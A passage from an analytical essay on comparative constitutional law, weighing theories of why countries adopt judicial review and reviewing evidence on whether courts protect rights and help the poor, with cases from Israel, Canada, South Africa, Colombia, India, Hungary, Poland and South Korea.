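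This is persuasive about the white government, but the African National Congress (ANC) had to agree too, and it expected to win every election for years. Hirschl suggests that the ANC wanted to reassure investors and keep money in the country. That may be part of the answer, but the ANC had also suffered under a parliament that no court could restrain, and it had proposed its own bill of rights in 1988.

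**Israel's** parliament, the Knesset, passed two Basic Laws in March 1992, one protecting human dignity and liberty and the other protecting the freedom to choose an occupation. As Goldstein summarizes Hirschl's account, the threatened elite were secular, mostly affluent Jews of European descent. Their challengers were Jews from North Africa, the Middle East and Ethiopia, who were often religious; the ultra-Orthodox; Arab citizens; and roughly a million recent immigrants from the former Soviet Union. All these groups were gaining votes. The main judicial appointments committee also fitted the theory, because judges and practicing lawyers held five of its nine seats.

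Hirschl notes that the reform had supporters in both the governing Likud party and the opposition Labor party, which he takes as proof that it was about more than party competition. But only 32 of the Knesset's 120 members voted for the law on human dignity, with 21 against. The law did not explicitly say that judges could strike down legislation, and the Supreme Court announced only in 1995 that they could. Some of the 32 may well have intended this, but it seems unlikely that everyone who voted for the law was carrying out a plan to save the old elite.

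**Canada** adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982, two years after voters in French-speaking Quebec rejected a separatist government's plan for sovereignty. In Hirschl's account, a business-friendly, English-speaking establishment used the Charter to resist Quebec separatism and the demands of a more diverse population. The Charter's text partly supports him. Its "notwithstanding" clause lets parliament or a province override many rights, including free expression and equality, for five years at a time. But the clause doesn't cover the right of English-speaking minorities to schooling in their own language, which limited what Quebec could do. On most other subjects, the clause fits his account less well, because it let the establishment's rivals override the Charter fairly easily.

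**New Zealand** is the weakest case. According to Goldstein, Hirschl emphasizes that people of European descent fell from over 90 percent of the population in the late 1970s to under 75 percent by the mid-1990s, while free-market reforms increased inequality and new parties appeared. These facts show why an elite might have felt threatened, but not that the threat led it to pass the Bill of Rights Act in 1990. The act is an ordinary law that a later parliament can repeal, and it does not let judges strike down legislation. Hirschl replies that the courts soon treated it as something stronger. In 1994, for example, the Court of Appeal held that being an ordinary law did not weaken the act where it applied, but politicians in 1990 could not have counted on such rulings.

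Some of Hirschl's best evidence comes from outside his four cases. For many years Britain refused to write the European Convention on Human Rights into its own law, yet it enthusiastically put the same rights into the constitutions of African colonies about to become independent, including the Gold Coast (now Ghana), Nigeria and Kenya. Hirschl argues that Britain wanted to protect white settlers, urban professionals and foreign investors from the new majorities. It is hard to think of a principle that would explain why judges were needed to enforce these rights in Africa but not in Britain.

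### Courts as insurance

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg offers a simpler theory. A party that may lose the next election sets up a strong court as insurance, so that the court can restrain the winner.

Suppose that, compared with a weak court, a strong court leaves a party with one point less influence in each year it governs and two points more in each year it is in opposition. A party that expects to govern 80 percent of the time would lose an average of 0.8 points a year and gain 0.4, so it should prefer a weak court. A party that expects to govern half the time would lose 0.5 and gain 1, so it should prefer a strong one. With these numbers, a party should want a strong court if it expects to govern less than two thirds of the time.

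Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* compares three Asian countries that became democracies at about the same time. In Taiwan, one dominant party controlled the transition, and the court remained fairly weak and dependent on politicians. Mongolia's former Communists were strong but could not ignore the new opposition parties, and in 1992 the country created a court with moderate independence. In South Korea, three parties of about equal strength had to agree, and none could be confident of winning. They created the strongest of the three courts in 1988.

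A similar logic applied in France, though its regime did not change. Until 1974, only a few senior officials could ask the Constitutional Council to review a new law. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a center-right politician, then extended this right to groups of legislators, which in practice meant the opposition. His allies became the opposition when the Socialists won power in 1981. Ginsburg and Versteeg describe how the council then restrained the Socialists' more radical plans.

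A few cases chosen by a theory's author can't show that it holds generally. Ginsburg's *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, an early statistical test using data from only eighteen countries in Eastern Europe, found that countries created stronger and more independent courts where politics was divided or deadlocked. Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg's *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014) covers 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. It compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as their legal traditions, can't produce the result. It also allows for the possibility that countries copy each other.

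They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of constitutional review, but no general evidence that ideas, federalism or international norms do. This is the best evidence against the benign explanations, though researchers can measure parties' strength in parliament more easily than politicians' sincerity. It is less useful for deciding between Ginsburg and Hirschl, because both expect politicians to give power to judges when they fear losing elections.

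Hirschl accepts that the insurance theory explains a good deal about countries leaving authoritarian rule, when nobody knows who will win elections. He thinks it misses conflicts over religion, language and culture that don't follow party lines, in countries such as Israel. Labor and Likud both backed the 1992 laws, but that is not strong evidence against the theory. The two parties had been close rivals for years, so both had reason to fear losing, and Likud did lose three months after the laws passed.

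### What if the minorities wanted it?

The legal scholar David Erdos disagrees with Hirschl about who supports reform in Westminster countries, meaning those with British-style parliaments. In *Delegating Rights Protection*, Erdos (2010) compares 36 democracies and concludes that Westminster countries went without bills of rights for so long because they had a British heritage and never had a clear political break. In his view, support for bills of rights then grew among people who care more about equality and personal freedom than about material interests. He argues that this support leads to a bill of rights only when a political event, or "trigger", gives a government its own reason to act.

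Evidence from Canada fits poorly with the hegemonic preservation thesis. If the Charter was a defense against minorities and other outsiders, those groups should have opposed it. *The birth of Canada's Charter (1982)*, a conference paper by Erdos, counted about 70 groups that told a parliamentary committee they supported a Charter that legislators could not easily repeal. Over half, 38, campaigned for social equality. About a third of the supporters represented ethnic and cultural minorities, and 13 percent represented women. These groups also changed the text, for example by securing protection for disabled people. The center-left Liberals led the reform with support from the social democrats, while the Conservatives were reluctant and business was at best indifferent.

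Erdos found much the same in Britain. Labour passed the Human Rights Act in 1998, with backing from civil liberties, anti-racist, disability and gay rights groups, and the Conservatives tried to block it. Labour had just won a majority of 179 seats, so it was neither a declining elite nor a party worried about the next election. Erdos thinks 18 years in opposition prompted Labour to act, especially the years under Margaret Thatcher, whose government it considered authoritarian.

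Erdos concedes that Canada comes closer to Hirschl's logic. The trigger there was the Liberal government's need to unite the country against Quebec nationalism, although the Liberals had just returned to power and were acting from strength. It is quite possible that minority groups supported the Charter for their own reasons while Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau mainly wanted to weaken separatism. Erdos also attributes Australia's failure to adopt a national bill of rights to the lack of a trigger. That explanation risks being circular unless one can recognize a trigger before knowing whether a reform followed.

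The theories overlap, but each makes some predictions that the others don't:

| Theory | Who pushes for strong courts? | When? | What only this theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic preservation | A long-dominant elite, with business and senior judges | When excluded groups gain ground in elections | The rising groups oppose the reform |
| Insurance | Any party unsure of winning | When elections are hard to predict | Evenly matched parties create the strongest courts |
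| Erdos's triggers | Equality and civil liberties groups, through sympathetic parties | After an event that gives leaders a motive | A secure government may act, with minorities' support |

South Africa best fits the hegemonic preservation theory, South Korea the insurance theory, and Britain Erdos's theory, partly because the theories were developed for different situations. Erdos's theory is about stable democracies, so South Africa isn't evidence against it. Since a different theory fits each country, nobody can infer why a country empowered its judges just from the fact that it did.

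### Israel's conflict over its court

Israel offers a test of Hirschl's argument, because the groups he described as a threat to the old elite eventually gained enough power to challenge the court. If he is right, they should have tried to take back the power that the elite had given to the court.

Resentment of the court began long before the Basic Laws. In 1979 it ordered the government to move a settlement built on Palestinian villagers' land, and supporters of the settlers began looking for ways around the ruling. In 1999 at least 250,000 ultra-Orthodox Jews protested against rulings that had weakened religious authorities. According to the Century Foundation, an American think tank, right-wing politicians, media outlets and activist groups turned these complaints into a broad campaign from about 2009. They portrayed the judges as a left-wing elite that had lost elections and was governing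 through the courts. This argument is close to a popular version of the hegemonic preservation thesis.

In January 2023, a new coalition government of Benjamin Netanyahu's Likud and ultra-Orthodox and religious nationalist parties announced a judicial overhaul. The plan would have given the government control over judicial appointments and let a bare majority of the Knesset override the Supreme Court. Hundreds of thousands of people, including many reserve officers and technology workers, protested for months. The Knesset passed only one major part of the plan that July, an amendment that stopped judges from overturning government decisions for being extremely unreasonable. On January 1, 2024, the Supreme Court struck down the amendment by eight votes to seven. The court had never before struck down part of a Basic Law.

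The two sides were much as Hirschl would have predicted. A largely secular and better-off movement defended the court against a coalition that drew heavily on religious and Middle Eastern Jews. His three conditions also help explain the campaign against the court, which attacked the judges' reputation for impartiality, their method of appointment and their rulings.

But the two sides of the conflict don't fully match an old elite and the people it excluded. Likud had led most of Israel's governments since 1977, so it was not an outsider, and Netanyahu was on trial for corruption. Parties representing Arab citizens, another of the groups supposedly threatening the old elite, opposed the overhaul. The court also hadn't reliably sided with the left. The Century Foundation reports that the court struck down only twenty laws in nearly thirty years, and in most cases only a single clause. Lawyers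 for Palestinians complain that it has approved far more of Israel's policy in the occupied territories than it has stopped.

The insurance theory fits what happened next well. In March 2025 the Knesset passed a law changing the committee that chooses judges, but the final version did not give the government control. The law replaces the bar association's two members with one lawyer chosen by the coalition and one chosen by the opposition. A new Supreme Court justice will need the support of at least one member from each political side, and the three sitting justices on the committee will lose their combined power to block a candidate. The change was to take effect only after the next election, due by October 2026, and polls at the time suggested that the coalition would lose. A government that expects to lose has good reason to want the opposition to have a veto. The coalition may also have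 wanted to avoid more protests. The opposition boycotted the vote and saw the law as an attempt to make judges dependent on politicians.

Both the 1992 reform and the 2025 law came from politicians thinking about who would control the court, but they reached opposite conclusions about how much influence the legal profession should have.

### Do selfish motives make bad courts?

Even if Hirschl is right about every case, courts could still serve people other than those who created them. A party that wants protection in opposition needs judges who will protect whoever is in opposition, including its enemies. Legislators also have to write rights in general terms, so other people can use them. South Africa's white government wanted protection for property, but the new Constitutional Court's first landmark rights ruling, in 1995, abolished the death penalty.

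Judges also outlast the politicians who empower them and may develop views of their own. Israel's 1992 laws don't mention equality, yet the Supreme Court derived a right to it from human dignity and used the laws to support women and gay people. These rulings fit the secular elite's values, so they don't refute Hirschl's argument, but they did help people who had suffered discrimination.

Motives matter when they affect the design of a court. An elite that chooses the judges and writes strong property rights into the constitution improves its odds in later cases. Good motives don't guarantee the outcome, though, because a sincere reformer can create a court that later judges use to strike down a minimum wage. Whatever the founders' motives, we can find out whom a court helps by looking at who wins there.

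## Who wins once rights are enforced in court?

A negative right stops the government from interfering with people, and a positive right entitles them to its help. As Dorf (2011) points out in *Whence Cometh Social and Economic Rights?*, Americans have a constitutional right not to be beaten by the police, but no constitutional right to police help while someone else is beating them. Many other countries' constitutions also include positive rights, such as the right to housing, health care or schooling.

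The distinction matters because poor people often need things that negative rights don't provide. Protection against unlawful home searches, for example, does little for a homeless person. A court could therefore protect civil liberties very well and still do nothing about poverty.

In practice the two kinds of right overlap. Fredman (2006) writes that the rigid separation between them is under increasing strain in human rights rulings. For example, lawyers usually class the right to a fair criminal trial as a negative right, but the government has to pay for the judge, the courtroom and often the defendant's lawyer.

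### What Hirschl counted

In *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), Hirschl examined how the highest courts of Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa decided claims under their new bills of rights. He sorted them into negative claims, positive claims and collective claims, in which a community claims some public good, and then looked closely at four areas.

| Area | Hirschl's category | What he found |
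|---|---|---|
| Rights of criminal suspects | Negative | Real gains |
| Free expression, and equal treatment of gay people | Negative | Real gains |
| Housing, health care, education and welfare | Positive | Few gains, with a mixed record in South Africa |
| Unions and freedom of occupation | Positive | Losses for unions in Canada and Israel |

Negative claims made up 80 to 90 percent of the bill of rights cases in these courts, and they generally succeeded far more often than other claims. The exception was South Africa, where positive claims succeeded more often than even negative claims did in the other three countries, as McClain and Fleming (2005) point out in *Constitutionalism, Judicial Review, and Progressive Change*.

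South Africa was also the only one of the four whose constitution contained explicit positive rights. The poor results elsewhere may therefore reflect what politicians left out as much as what judges wanted. Hirschl answers that judges could have found such rights in broader guarantees if they had wanted to. His best example is Israel, where Justice Aharon Barak treated property as part of the right to human dignity but wrote that education, health care and social welfare were "not, so it seems", part of it.

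Success rates are also a poor guide to who benefits. Suppose a court grants 40 percent of 90 negative claims and 60 percent of 10 positive claims. Positive claims succeed more often, but the court has granted 36 negative claims and only 6 positive ones. Neither the success rates nor the number of wins shows how many people each ruling affected. A health care ruling can change treatment across a country, while a ruling for one defendant may affect nobody else.

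### Did bills of rights increase inequality?

Hirschl compared these rulings with figures on inequality, which rose in Canada, Israel and New Zealand after they adopted bills of rights. Goldstein reports that inequality also worsened in South Africa, though by other accounts it stayed about as extreme as under apartheid. Hirschl thinks bills of rights contributed to the rise in inequality because they often protected business from regulation and redistribution.

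Goldstein calls this a "claim-by-coincidence" and says it would be more persuasive if Hirschl could name countries without judicial review where inequality had not risen. Hirschl lacks a comparison case, the equivalent of County B in the school desegregation example. Britain is a useful comparison, but it doesn't support his argument, because income inequality rose sharply there in the 1980s, well before the Human Rights Act of 1998.

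Hirschl argued in 2000 that the United States is a bad place to measure the effects of judicial review, because it is too old there to compare before and after. He preferred Canada, Israel and New Zealand, partly because he thought their political and economic systems had otherwise stayed much the same.

This is wrong for New Zealand, for reasons his own book describes. The Bill of Rights Act came in the middle of the free-market reforms of 1984 to 1994. Those reforms are a much more obvious cause of rising inequality than an act that doesn't let judges strike down laws.

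McClain and Fleming suggest that the worldwide turn toward free markets may have shaped both economic policy and how judges read the new bills of rights. In *The Death of Socio-Economic Rights* (2011), O'Connell supports Hirschl by finding that national courts have converged on "market friendly" ideas of rights. But O'Connell treats this convergence as part of a global economic trend, which fits McClain and Fleming's explanation at least as well as Hirschl's.

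The union cases support Hirschl better than the national trends do, because they show judges using a bill of rights to remove a particular protection. But a few labor rulings seem unlikely to explain much of a country's rise in inequality.

His weaker claim, which is harder to answer, is that defenders of judicial review cannot point to any lasting redistribution of wealth that a bill of rights produced. Hirschl and Rosevear (2011), in *Constitutional law meets comparative politics*, add that how far courts protect social welfare rights does not correlate with the welfare that countries provide. This makes it doubtful that courts are a major source of welfare, but people may sue most where provision is worst, which would hide a modest benefit.

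Goldstein replies, as do McClain and Fleming, that hardly anyone had promised redistribution through courts. Several leading American scholars do think the Constitution guarantees a minimum level of welfare, but they expect legislatures to provide it. Lawrence Sager calls such guarantees "judicially underenforced". He thinks they bind Congress even though no judge will order it to create a welfare program. Once a program exists, judges can make sure it treats people fairly. This reply accepts most of what Hirschl found, just as the similar reply to Rosenberg accepted most of his findings.

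### Women and same-sex couples

McClain and Fleming's stronger objection is that Hirschl defines progress too narrowly. None of his four areas covers equality between the sexes, although women's groups had campaigned for equality clauses in Canada and South Africa.

They give several examples of what he missed. In *Moge v. Moge* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a man's argument that his former wife should support herself. The judges took into account that divorce often impoverishes women, and that men's earning power depends partly on their wives' work at home. The court decided the case under the divorce statute, but the judge who wrote the main opinion later said she had interpreted the statute with the Charter's equality values in mind.

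South Africa's equality clause also had effects outside the courts, which a count of rulings would miss. Under earlier versions of customary law, a married woman often had the legal status of a child. The country's Law Commission consulted traditional leaders and women's groups, and in 1998 Parliament gave wives in customary marriages full power to own property, sign contracts and go to court. The law was a compromise that kept polygamy and bride price.

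Hirschl also classes gay rights victories as negative ones, in which the state agreed to leave people alone, and this is debatable. It describes the end of laws against gay sex, but South Africa's Constitutional Court also struck down rules that gave benefits to judges' spouses and not to their same-sex partners. In Canada, *M. v. H.* (1999) allowed a woman to claim financial support from her former female partner. The claimants in these cases wanted benefits or support, and counting such cases as positive rights victories would make the courts look more generous.

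But it would not make them look much more generous to the poor. In *Moge* and *M. v. H.* the money came from a former partner, and some Canadian scholars whom McClain and Fleming cite worry that rulings like these shift responsibility for poverty from the state to the family. McClain and Fleming also accept that Canadian courts have mostly refused to treat economic inequality as a violation of the Charter's equality clause.

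The two sides disagree about how to interpret some of the victories in Israel. Hirschl presents a dispute over women's prayer at the Western Wall in Jerusalem as part of the conflict between secular and religious Jews, with the court helping the secular side. But the women who sued were observant Jews who wanted to pray aloud together from a Torah scroll, and they got little support from secular Israelis. The court recognized their right to pray in their own way, then in 2003 ordered the government to prepare a separate site for them nearby. Their supporters called this "separate and unequal". It is hard to see the result as a victory for either a secular elite or the women.

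### How much reaches the poor?

The best way to test Hirschl's pessimism is to look at countries where people regularly sue for social rights. Brinks and Gauri (2012) did this for Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa in *The law's majestic equality*. They asked whether poor people made up a larger share of those who benefited from litigation than of the population. Litigation would favor the poor, for example, if they made up 40 percent of a country's population and 60 percent of the beneficiaries.

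By this measure, litigation favored the poor in India and South Africa, was neutral in Brazil and Indonesia, and was sharply biased against the poor in Nigeria. Brinks and Gauri also found that middle-class or otherwise privileged people did not dominate either the cases or the beneficiaries. Litigation often concerned primary education, which most poor families use, but, with some important exceptions, not primary health care.

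These results are considerably better than Hirschl's would suggest. But counting beneficiaries leaves out people who lose. If a court orders a hospital to buy one patient an expensive drug and the hospital's budget stays the same, other patients may get less.

Colombia, which was not among the five countries, gives more reason for concern. Colombians can file a *tutela*, a petition to protect a basic right, without a lawyer, and a judge must rule within ten days. By 2008 people were filing more than 140,000 a year about health care alone. Landau's *The Reality of Social Rights Enforcement* (2012) argues that most of this enforcement still helped middle-class and richer Colombians, who were more likely to know their rights and to have the means to claim them. The Constitutional Court also protected groups such as mortgage holders and public employees. Landau thinks judges had a political reason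 for this, because a court with middle-class support is harder to attack.

Landau's disagreement with Brinks and Gauri is probably smaller than it looks. A single order about schools can help millions of people, far more than thousands of successful petitions for individual patients. A country's overall result may therefore depend on whether its courts have issued a few very large rulings that officials obeyed.

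India's constitution originally listed most social goals as principles that no court could enforce, but the Supreme Court read some of them into the right to life. In 2001 a civil liberties group sued because people were going hungry while the government's grain stores were full. That November the court ordered every state to serve a cooked lunch in government primary schools within six months. Many states missed the deadline, but the program eventually fed more than 100 million children.

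Even so, *A Qualified Hope* (2019), a collection on the Indian court edited by Rosenberg, Sudhir Krishnaswamy and Shishir Bail, concludes that the court has helped disadvantaged people in some fields, but that its rulings have often achieved little without support from officials or social movements. This is close to Rosenberg's view of American courts, though somewhat more hopeful.

### Why do some rulings help the poor and others not?

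Who wins seems to depend most on the form of the remedy. An individual remedy benefits only the person who sued, so it favors the people most likely to sue. A collective remedy changes a policy for everyone in the same position. Landau concludes that the remedies most likely to help poor Colombians were broad orders under which judges supervised a reform for years, although many scholars had advised courts to avoid such ambitious orders.

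In 2008 Colombia's Constitutional Court moved beyond individual health petitions and ordered the government to end the gap between the insurance package for people in formal jobs and the smaller one for the poor. Patients could benefit from this order without filing a petition.

Individual claims can still help poor people who have access to a lawyer. In Brazil, João Biehl and colleagues (2016) studied 1,262 lawsuits for medicines in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul. Most of the patients were poor and relied on lawyers provided by the state. India made courts more accessible to poor people by letting almost anyone bring a case on behalf of those who couldn't afford to bring it themselves.

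Collective orders usually need someone to check that officials carry them out. India's Supreme Court appointed commissioners to report on hunger and on whether states were obeying its food orders. In 2004 Colombia's Constitutional Court combined the petitions of 1,150 families displaced by the country's armed conflict. It ordered a new policy for all displaced people, then held hearings and issued follow-up orders for years.

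Two South African cases suggest that organized claimants can partly make up for a lack of monitoring. In 2000 the Constitutional Court ruled for Irene Grootboom and several hundred other homeless people, holding that the government's housing program was unreasonable because it did nothing for those in desperate need. But the court did not monitor compliance, no strong national organization backed the claimants, and Grootboom still had no proper house when she died in 2008.

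The other case concerned nevirapine, a drug that greatly reduces the risk that a mother with HIV will infect her baby at birth. The manufacturer had offered to supply it free for five years, but the government limited it to a few pilot sites. The Treatment Action Campaign, a movement of people with HIV and their supporters, sued under the constitutional right to health care. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to let public hospitals and clinics prescribe the drug wherever doctors thought it appropriate. Hirschl himself called the ruling "potentially revolutionary".

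The judges did not supervise this order either, but the campaign did. It had already organized marches and trained volunteers, and it went back to court when one province delayed. Chilton and Versteeg, in *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights*, similarly describe litigation as only one of the tools that organized groups use. The order was also easier to carry out than the housing ruling. Although it enforced a positive right, much of it only required officials to stop preventing doctors from using a free drug, which is partly why it succeeded.

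Most social rights cost more than that. Versteeg (2025) argues that adding rights to a constitution can reduce respect for rights overall. Governments cannot afford to fulfill every right on a long list, and some rights conflict, so officials may treat the list as a set of aspirations and choose the ones they like. Versteeg calls this "rights inflation". It is a real danger where a government wants an excuse, but without a constitutional right to health care, the nevirapine campaign would have had a much weaker case.

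An open, collective procedure does not always favor the poor either, because better-off people can use it too. In 2000 India's Supreme Court decided a public interest case about garbage in Delhi. Slum residents had not brought the case, but the judges blamed the slums for much of the problem. They said that giving free land to someone who had settled illegally on public land was like rewarding a pickpocket, and they told the authorities to stop new slums from forming.

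## Are rights safer in countries with independent courts?

Governments generally kill, torture and jail fewer opponents in countries where judges are independent in practice. Chilton and Versteeg accept that judicial independence and respect for rights are correlated, but they find that independent courts don't make constitutional rights more effective. These findings seem to conflict, because independent courts should protect people mainly by enforcing the constitution.

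An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose researchers score countries from 0 to 100 on respect for free speech, then average the scores within four groups:

| | No independent court | Independent court |
|---|---|---|
| No written right to free speech | 40 | 60 |
| Written right to free speech | 45 | 65 |

Countries with an independent court score 20 points higher. But countries with a written right score only 5 points higher, whether or not they have such a court. If courts made written rights work, the right should make a bigger difference in countries with a court to enforce it. For example, if countries with both had scored 75 instead of 65, the difference would be 15 points with a court and 5 without.

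Chilton and Versteeg looked for that extra benefit with a regression of this form:

Respect*ᵢₜ* = β₀ + β₁Right*ᵢₜ* + β₂Court*ᵢₜ* + β₃(Right*ᵢₜ* × Court*ᵢₜ*) + controls + error

*i* is the country and *t* the year. Right is 1 if the constitution contains the right and 0 if it doesn't. Court is 1 if the country has an independent court and 0 if it doesn't. Their product, called the interaction term, is 1 only when a country has both. In the table above, β₁ is 5, β₂ is 20 and β₃ is 0. If the last group had scored 75, β₃ would be 10.

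### Nine rights on paper and in practice

Chilton and Versteeg recorded which constitutions contained each of nine rights between 1946 and 2010. For most of these rights, they measured how far governments respected them using scores that other researchers had derived from the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. For gender equality, they used an index of women's position, and for education and health care, they used government spending. Their comparisons of outcomes begin only around 1980.

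The study counted a country as having an independent constitutional court if its courts had the power of judicial review and its judiciary got the top score for independence, which was based mainly on the State Department's reports.

A country that writes union rights into its constitution may already treat workers well, so the constitutional right may not be the cause. To reduce this problem, the study used 87 constitutional rights to estimate how likely each constitution was to contain the right being studied. It then matched countries that had the right with similar countries that didn't. Its models also allowed for other differences, such as wealth and war.

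The table gives their estimates of β₃, the extra benefit of a written right in countries with an independent court. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if β₃ were zero. The last column removes lasting differences between countries, so it relies on changes within each country over time. The models use different scales, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes.

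| Right | Matched countries | No matching | Changes within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming unions | −0.41 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Forming political parties | 0.39 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Religion | 0.96 | 1.46* | 0.17 |
| Gender equality | −1.76 | 1.23 | −0.32 |
| Freedom from torture | 0.48 | 0.54* | 0.26 |
| Expression | −1.60 | 1.87* | 0.01 |
| Movement | −13.07* | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Education | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
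| Health care | −0.47 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

No right shows a clear benefit in the matched comparison, which Chilton and Versteeg prefer. Three rights show one when countries aren't matched, but none of the three passes the 5 percent test in the last column.

The large negative figure for freedom of movement does not show that courts harm it. In the same model β₂ is +13.95, so among countries with a written right to free movement, those with an independent court scored 0.88 higher. When two very large coefficients nearly cancel out, it is often because one of the four groups contains very few cases. The effect also disappears in the other two models.

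In the matched comparison, three written rights were associated with better treatment, namely the rights to form unions, form political parties and practice a religion, though the result for parties is no longer significant in the last model. People exercise all three through organizations, and Chilton and Versteeg think this explains the result. A union or church already has members and leaders who can organize a strike, petition or lawsuit when the government violates its rights, while people whose speech the government censors first have to find one another.

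### How much does the missing benefit prove?

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the data are too weak to show an effect. In the matched comparison for unions, the 95 percent confidence interval for β₃ runs from about −2.2 to +1.4, and the estimated effect of the written right itself is 0.8. So the data can't rule out that an independent court more than doubles the value of a right to unionize, or that it eliminates that value.

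The estimates for torture are also more favorable to courts than the overall conclusion. They are positive in all three models, statistically significant in one and close to significant in the other two. This is surprising, because Chilton and Versteeg consider torture especially hard for judges to prevent. It happens in secret, and governments seldom authorize it in a law that a court could strike down.

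One reason for the uncertainty is that most constitutions now contain most of these rights. By 2010, 97 percent guaranteed freedom of expression, which left few countries without that guarantee for comparison. After matching, every country with an independent court in the religion and expression samples also had the written right. For those two rights, the model can't separate the effect of having both an independent court and the written right from the effect of having the court alone.

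The outcome measures are also coarse. Many have only three levels, so a ruling that frees a hundred prisoners or reopens a newspaper may not change a country's score.

Reverse causation is another problem, since a government that intends to respect rights has less reason to attack its judges. One that plans to break the constitution may take over the court first, so the country leaves the "independent" group just as its rights record gets worse. If anything, this should make independent courts look more protective than they are, so it probably doesn't explain why the extra benefit is missing.

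The most important limitation is that β₃ doesn't measure everything a court does, because judges can protect people using ordinary statutes even if the constitution doesn't mention the right. In an early study of 53 countries, which Chilton and Versteeg cite, Frank Cross found that independent courts mattered more for protection against unreasonable searches where the constitution lacked that protection. In Chilton and Versteeg's own last model, β₂ is positive and significant for unions, parties and movement, so independent courts were associated with better treatment even without a written right. Their results give good reason to doubt that a court will make a bill of rights effective, but much weaker reason to think that courts are useless.

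### The evidence that courts do help

*De Facto Judicial Independence and Physical Integrity Rights* (Abouharb, Moyer and Schmidt, 2013) covers political killings, disappearances, political imprisonment and torture in 193 countries from 1981 to 2010. Each country's score runs from 0, for frequent abuses of all four kinds, to 8, for none. Countries without independent courts averaged about 3.5, and those with fully independent courts averaged about 6.5.

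Most of that gap disappears when we account for other differences between countries, such as wealth, democracy and civil war. An otherwise typical country in the sample would score about 4.45 without an independent court and 5.33 with one. That is roughly the difference between Tunisia in the 2000s and Brazil in much of the 1980s.

Abouharb and colleagues used a method called instrumental variables to deal with reverse causation. They predicted each country's judicial independence from characteristics that current politicians can't easily change, such as its latitude, its main religion and whether its legal system came from England or France. They then compared countries' rights records using these predictions instead of measured independence. The estimated benefit was about a fifth smaller than in an ordinary regression.

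The method works only if these characteristics affect abuses through the courts and not in some other way that the model leaves out. This is doubtful for religion and ethnic divisions, which could affect repression directly. The measures of independence and abuse also both draw on State Department reports, so an official who thinks badly of a government may give it low scores on both. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but independent courts seem likely to reduce abuses.

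According to Chilton and Versteeg, Charles Crabtree and Michael Nelson found in 2017 that independent courts are associated with more respect for "empowerment rights", such as free speech and voting. But they also found that such courts reduced the effect of some written rights and made no significant difference to the effect of others.

How politicians treat judges seems to matter much more than what the constitution says about them. Abouharb and colleagues found that formal guarantees of independence had a negligible effect on abuses after accounting for independence in practice. Hayo and Voigt, in *The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence*, studied up to 87 countries for as long as 61 years and found that formal guarantees were associated with only slightly more independence in practice.

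### Why courts may hold back

Chilton and Versteeg think judges often avoid using their power because they fear losing it. To protect private property, India's Supreme Court struck down land reforms in the 1960s and 1970s. Parliament kept overturning the rulings by amending the constitution, until the court gave way.

Judges can sometimes protect rights more effectively by avoiding a direct conflict with the government. A Russian law threatened to cancel the registration of newer religious groups, but the constitutional court interpreted it so that it did not apply to groups that already existed. Those groups kept their registration, and the court avoided declaring the law unconstitutional. Such caution protects some people, but it also means a court may stay out of the cases where a government most wants to violate a right.

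Judges may also agree with the majority, as Dahl argued about the United States. James Madison expected bills of rights to work better against a small group oppressing the majority than against a majority oppressing a minority. If he was right, a court could help restrain a would-be dictator but do little to protect an unpopular minority.

### How Hungary and Poland captured their courts

Court curbing means weakening a court's power, for example by adding judges, removing cases from it or changing how politicians choose its members. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, argues that courts have few defenses once a determined majority begins to curb them. They can declare the measures unlawful, but they rely on the same politicians to obey the ruling.

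Hungary's Constitutional Court was once among the boldest in the world. From 1990 to 1995 it struck down about a third of the laws it reviewed. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties. Fidesz gave itself the power to nominate judges alone, enlarged the court and filled the new seats, and took away the court's jurisdiction over many budget matters. It also ended a procedure that let any citizen challenge a law.

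Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) had a harder task. It won a majority of seats in October 2015 with 37 percent of the vote, but it could not amend the constitution alone. The previous government had appointed every judge on the fifteen-member Constitutional Tribunal. It had also made the first improper move when, just before leaving office, it filled five seats, including two that would not become vacant until after PiS took over.

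PiS used ordinary laws and simply refused to cooperate:

1. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear in any of the five judges. Parliament chose five of its own, and Duda swore them in during the night.
2. The Tribunal ruled that the old government was entitled to three of the seats and PiS to two. The government delayed publishing the rulings.
3. The Tribunal's chairman admitted only the two properly chosen PiS judges, leaving twelve at work. Parliament then passed a law requiring at least thirteen to hear a case and a two-thirds majority to decide one.
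4. The twelve judges struck down that law without following its rules. The government said the ruling was invalid and refused to publish it.
5. The chairman's term ended in December 2016. His successor, a PiS appointee, admitted the other three judges, and the Tribunal came under the government's control.

The Tribunal then began to help the government. In 2017 it upheld a law that gave recurring gatherings priority over other demonstrations and limited appeals against protest bans. After PiS lost the 2023 election, the new government refused to publish the captured Tribunal's rulings, so Poland still had no constitutional court that both sides accepted.

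Versteeg thinks courts can lower the risk of such an attack by building support in advance. Judges who rule for different groups over time give each group a reason to value the court. South Africa's Constitutional Court, for instance, struck down both apartheid laws and laws passed under the African National Congress. By contrast, PiS had little loyalty to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which had blocked important parts of the party's program when it governed from 2005 to 2007.

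This advice is sensible, but a court that tries to spread wins among different groups may rule for a powerful group over a weaker one that had the better case. Spreading wins also may not work against a party that wants no limits on its power.

### Two courts that held

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted the order within hours. Eleven days later the Assembly impeached him, with some members of his own party voting in favor, which suspended him from office. On April 4, 2025, all eight sitting justices of the Constitutional Court, including one he had chosen, voted to remove him. He left office, and the country held a new election in June.

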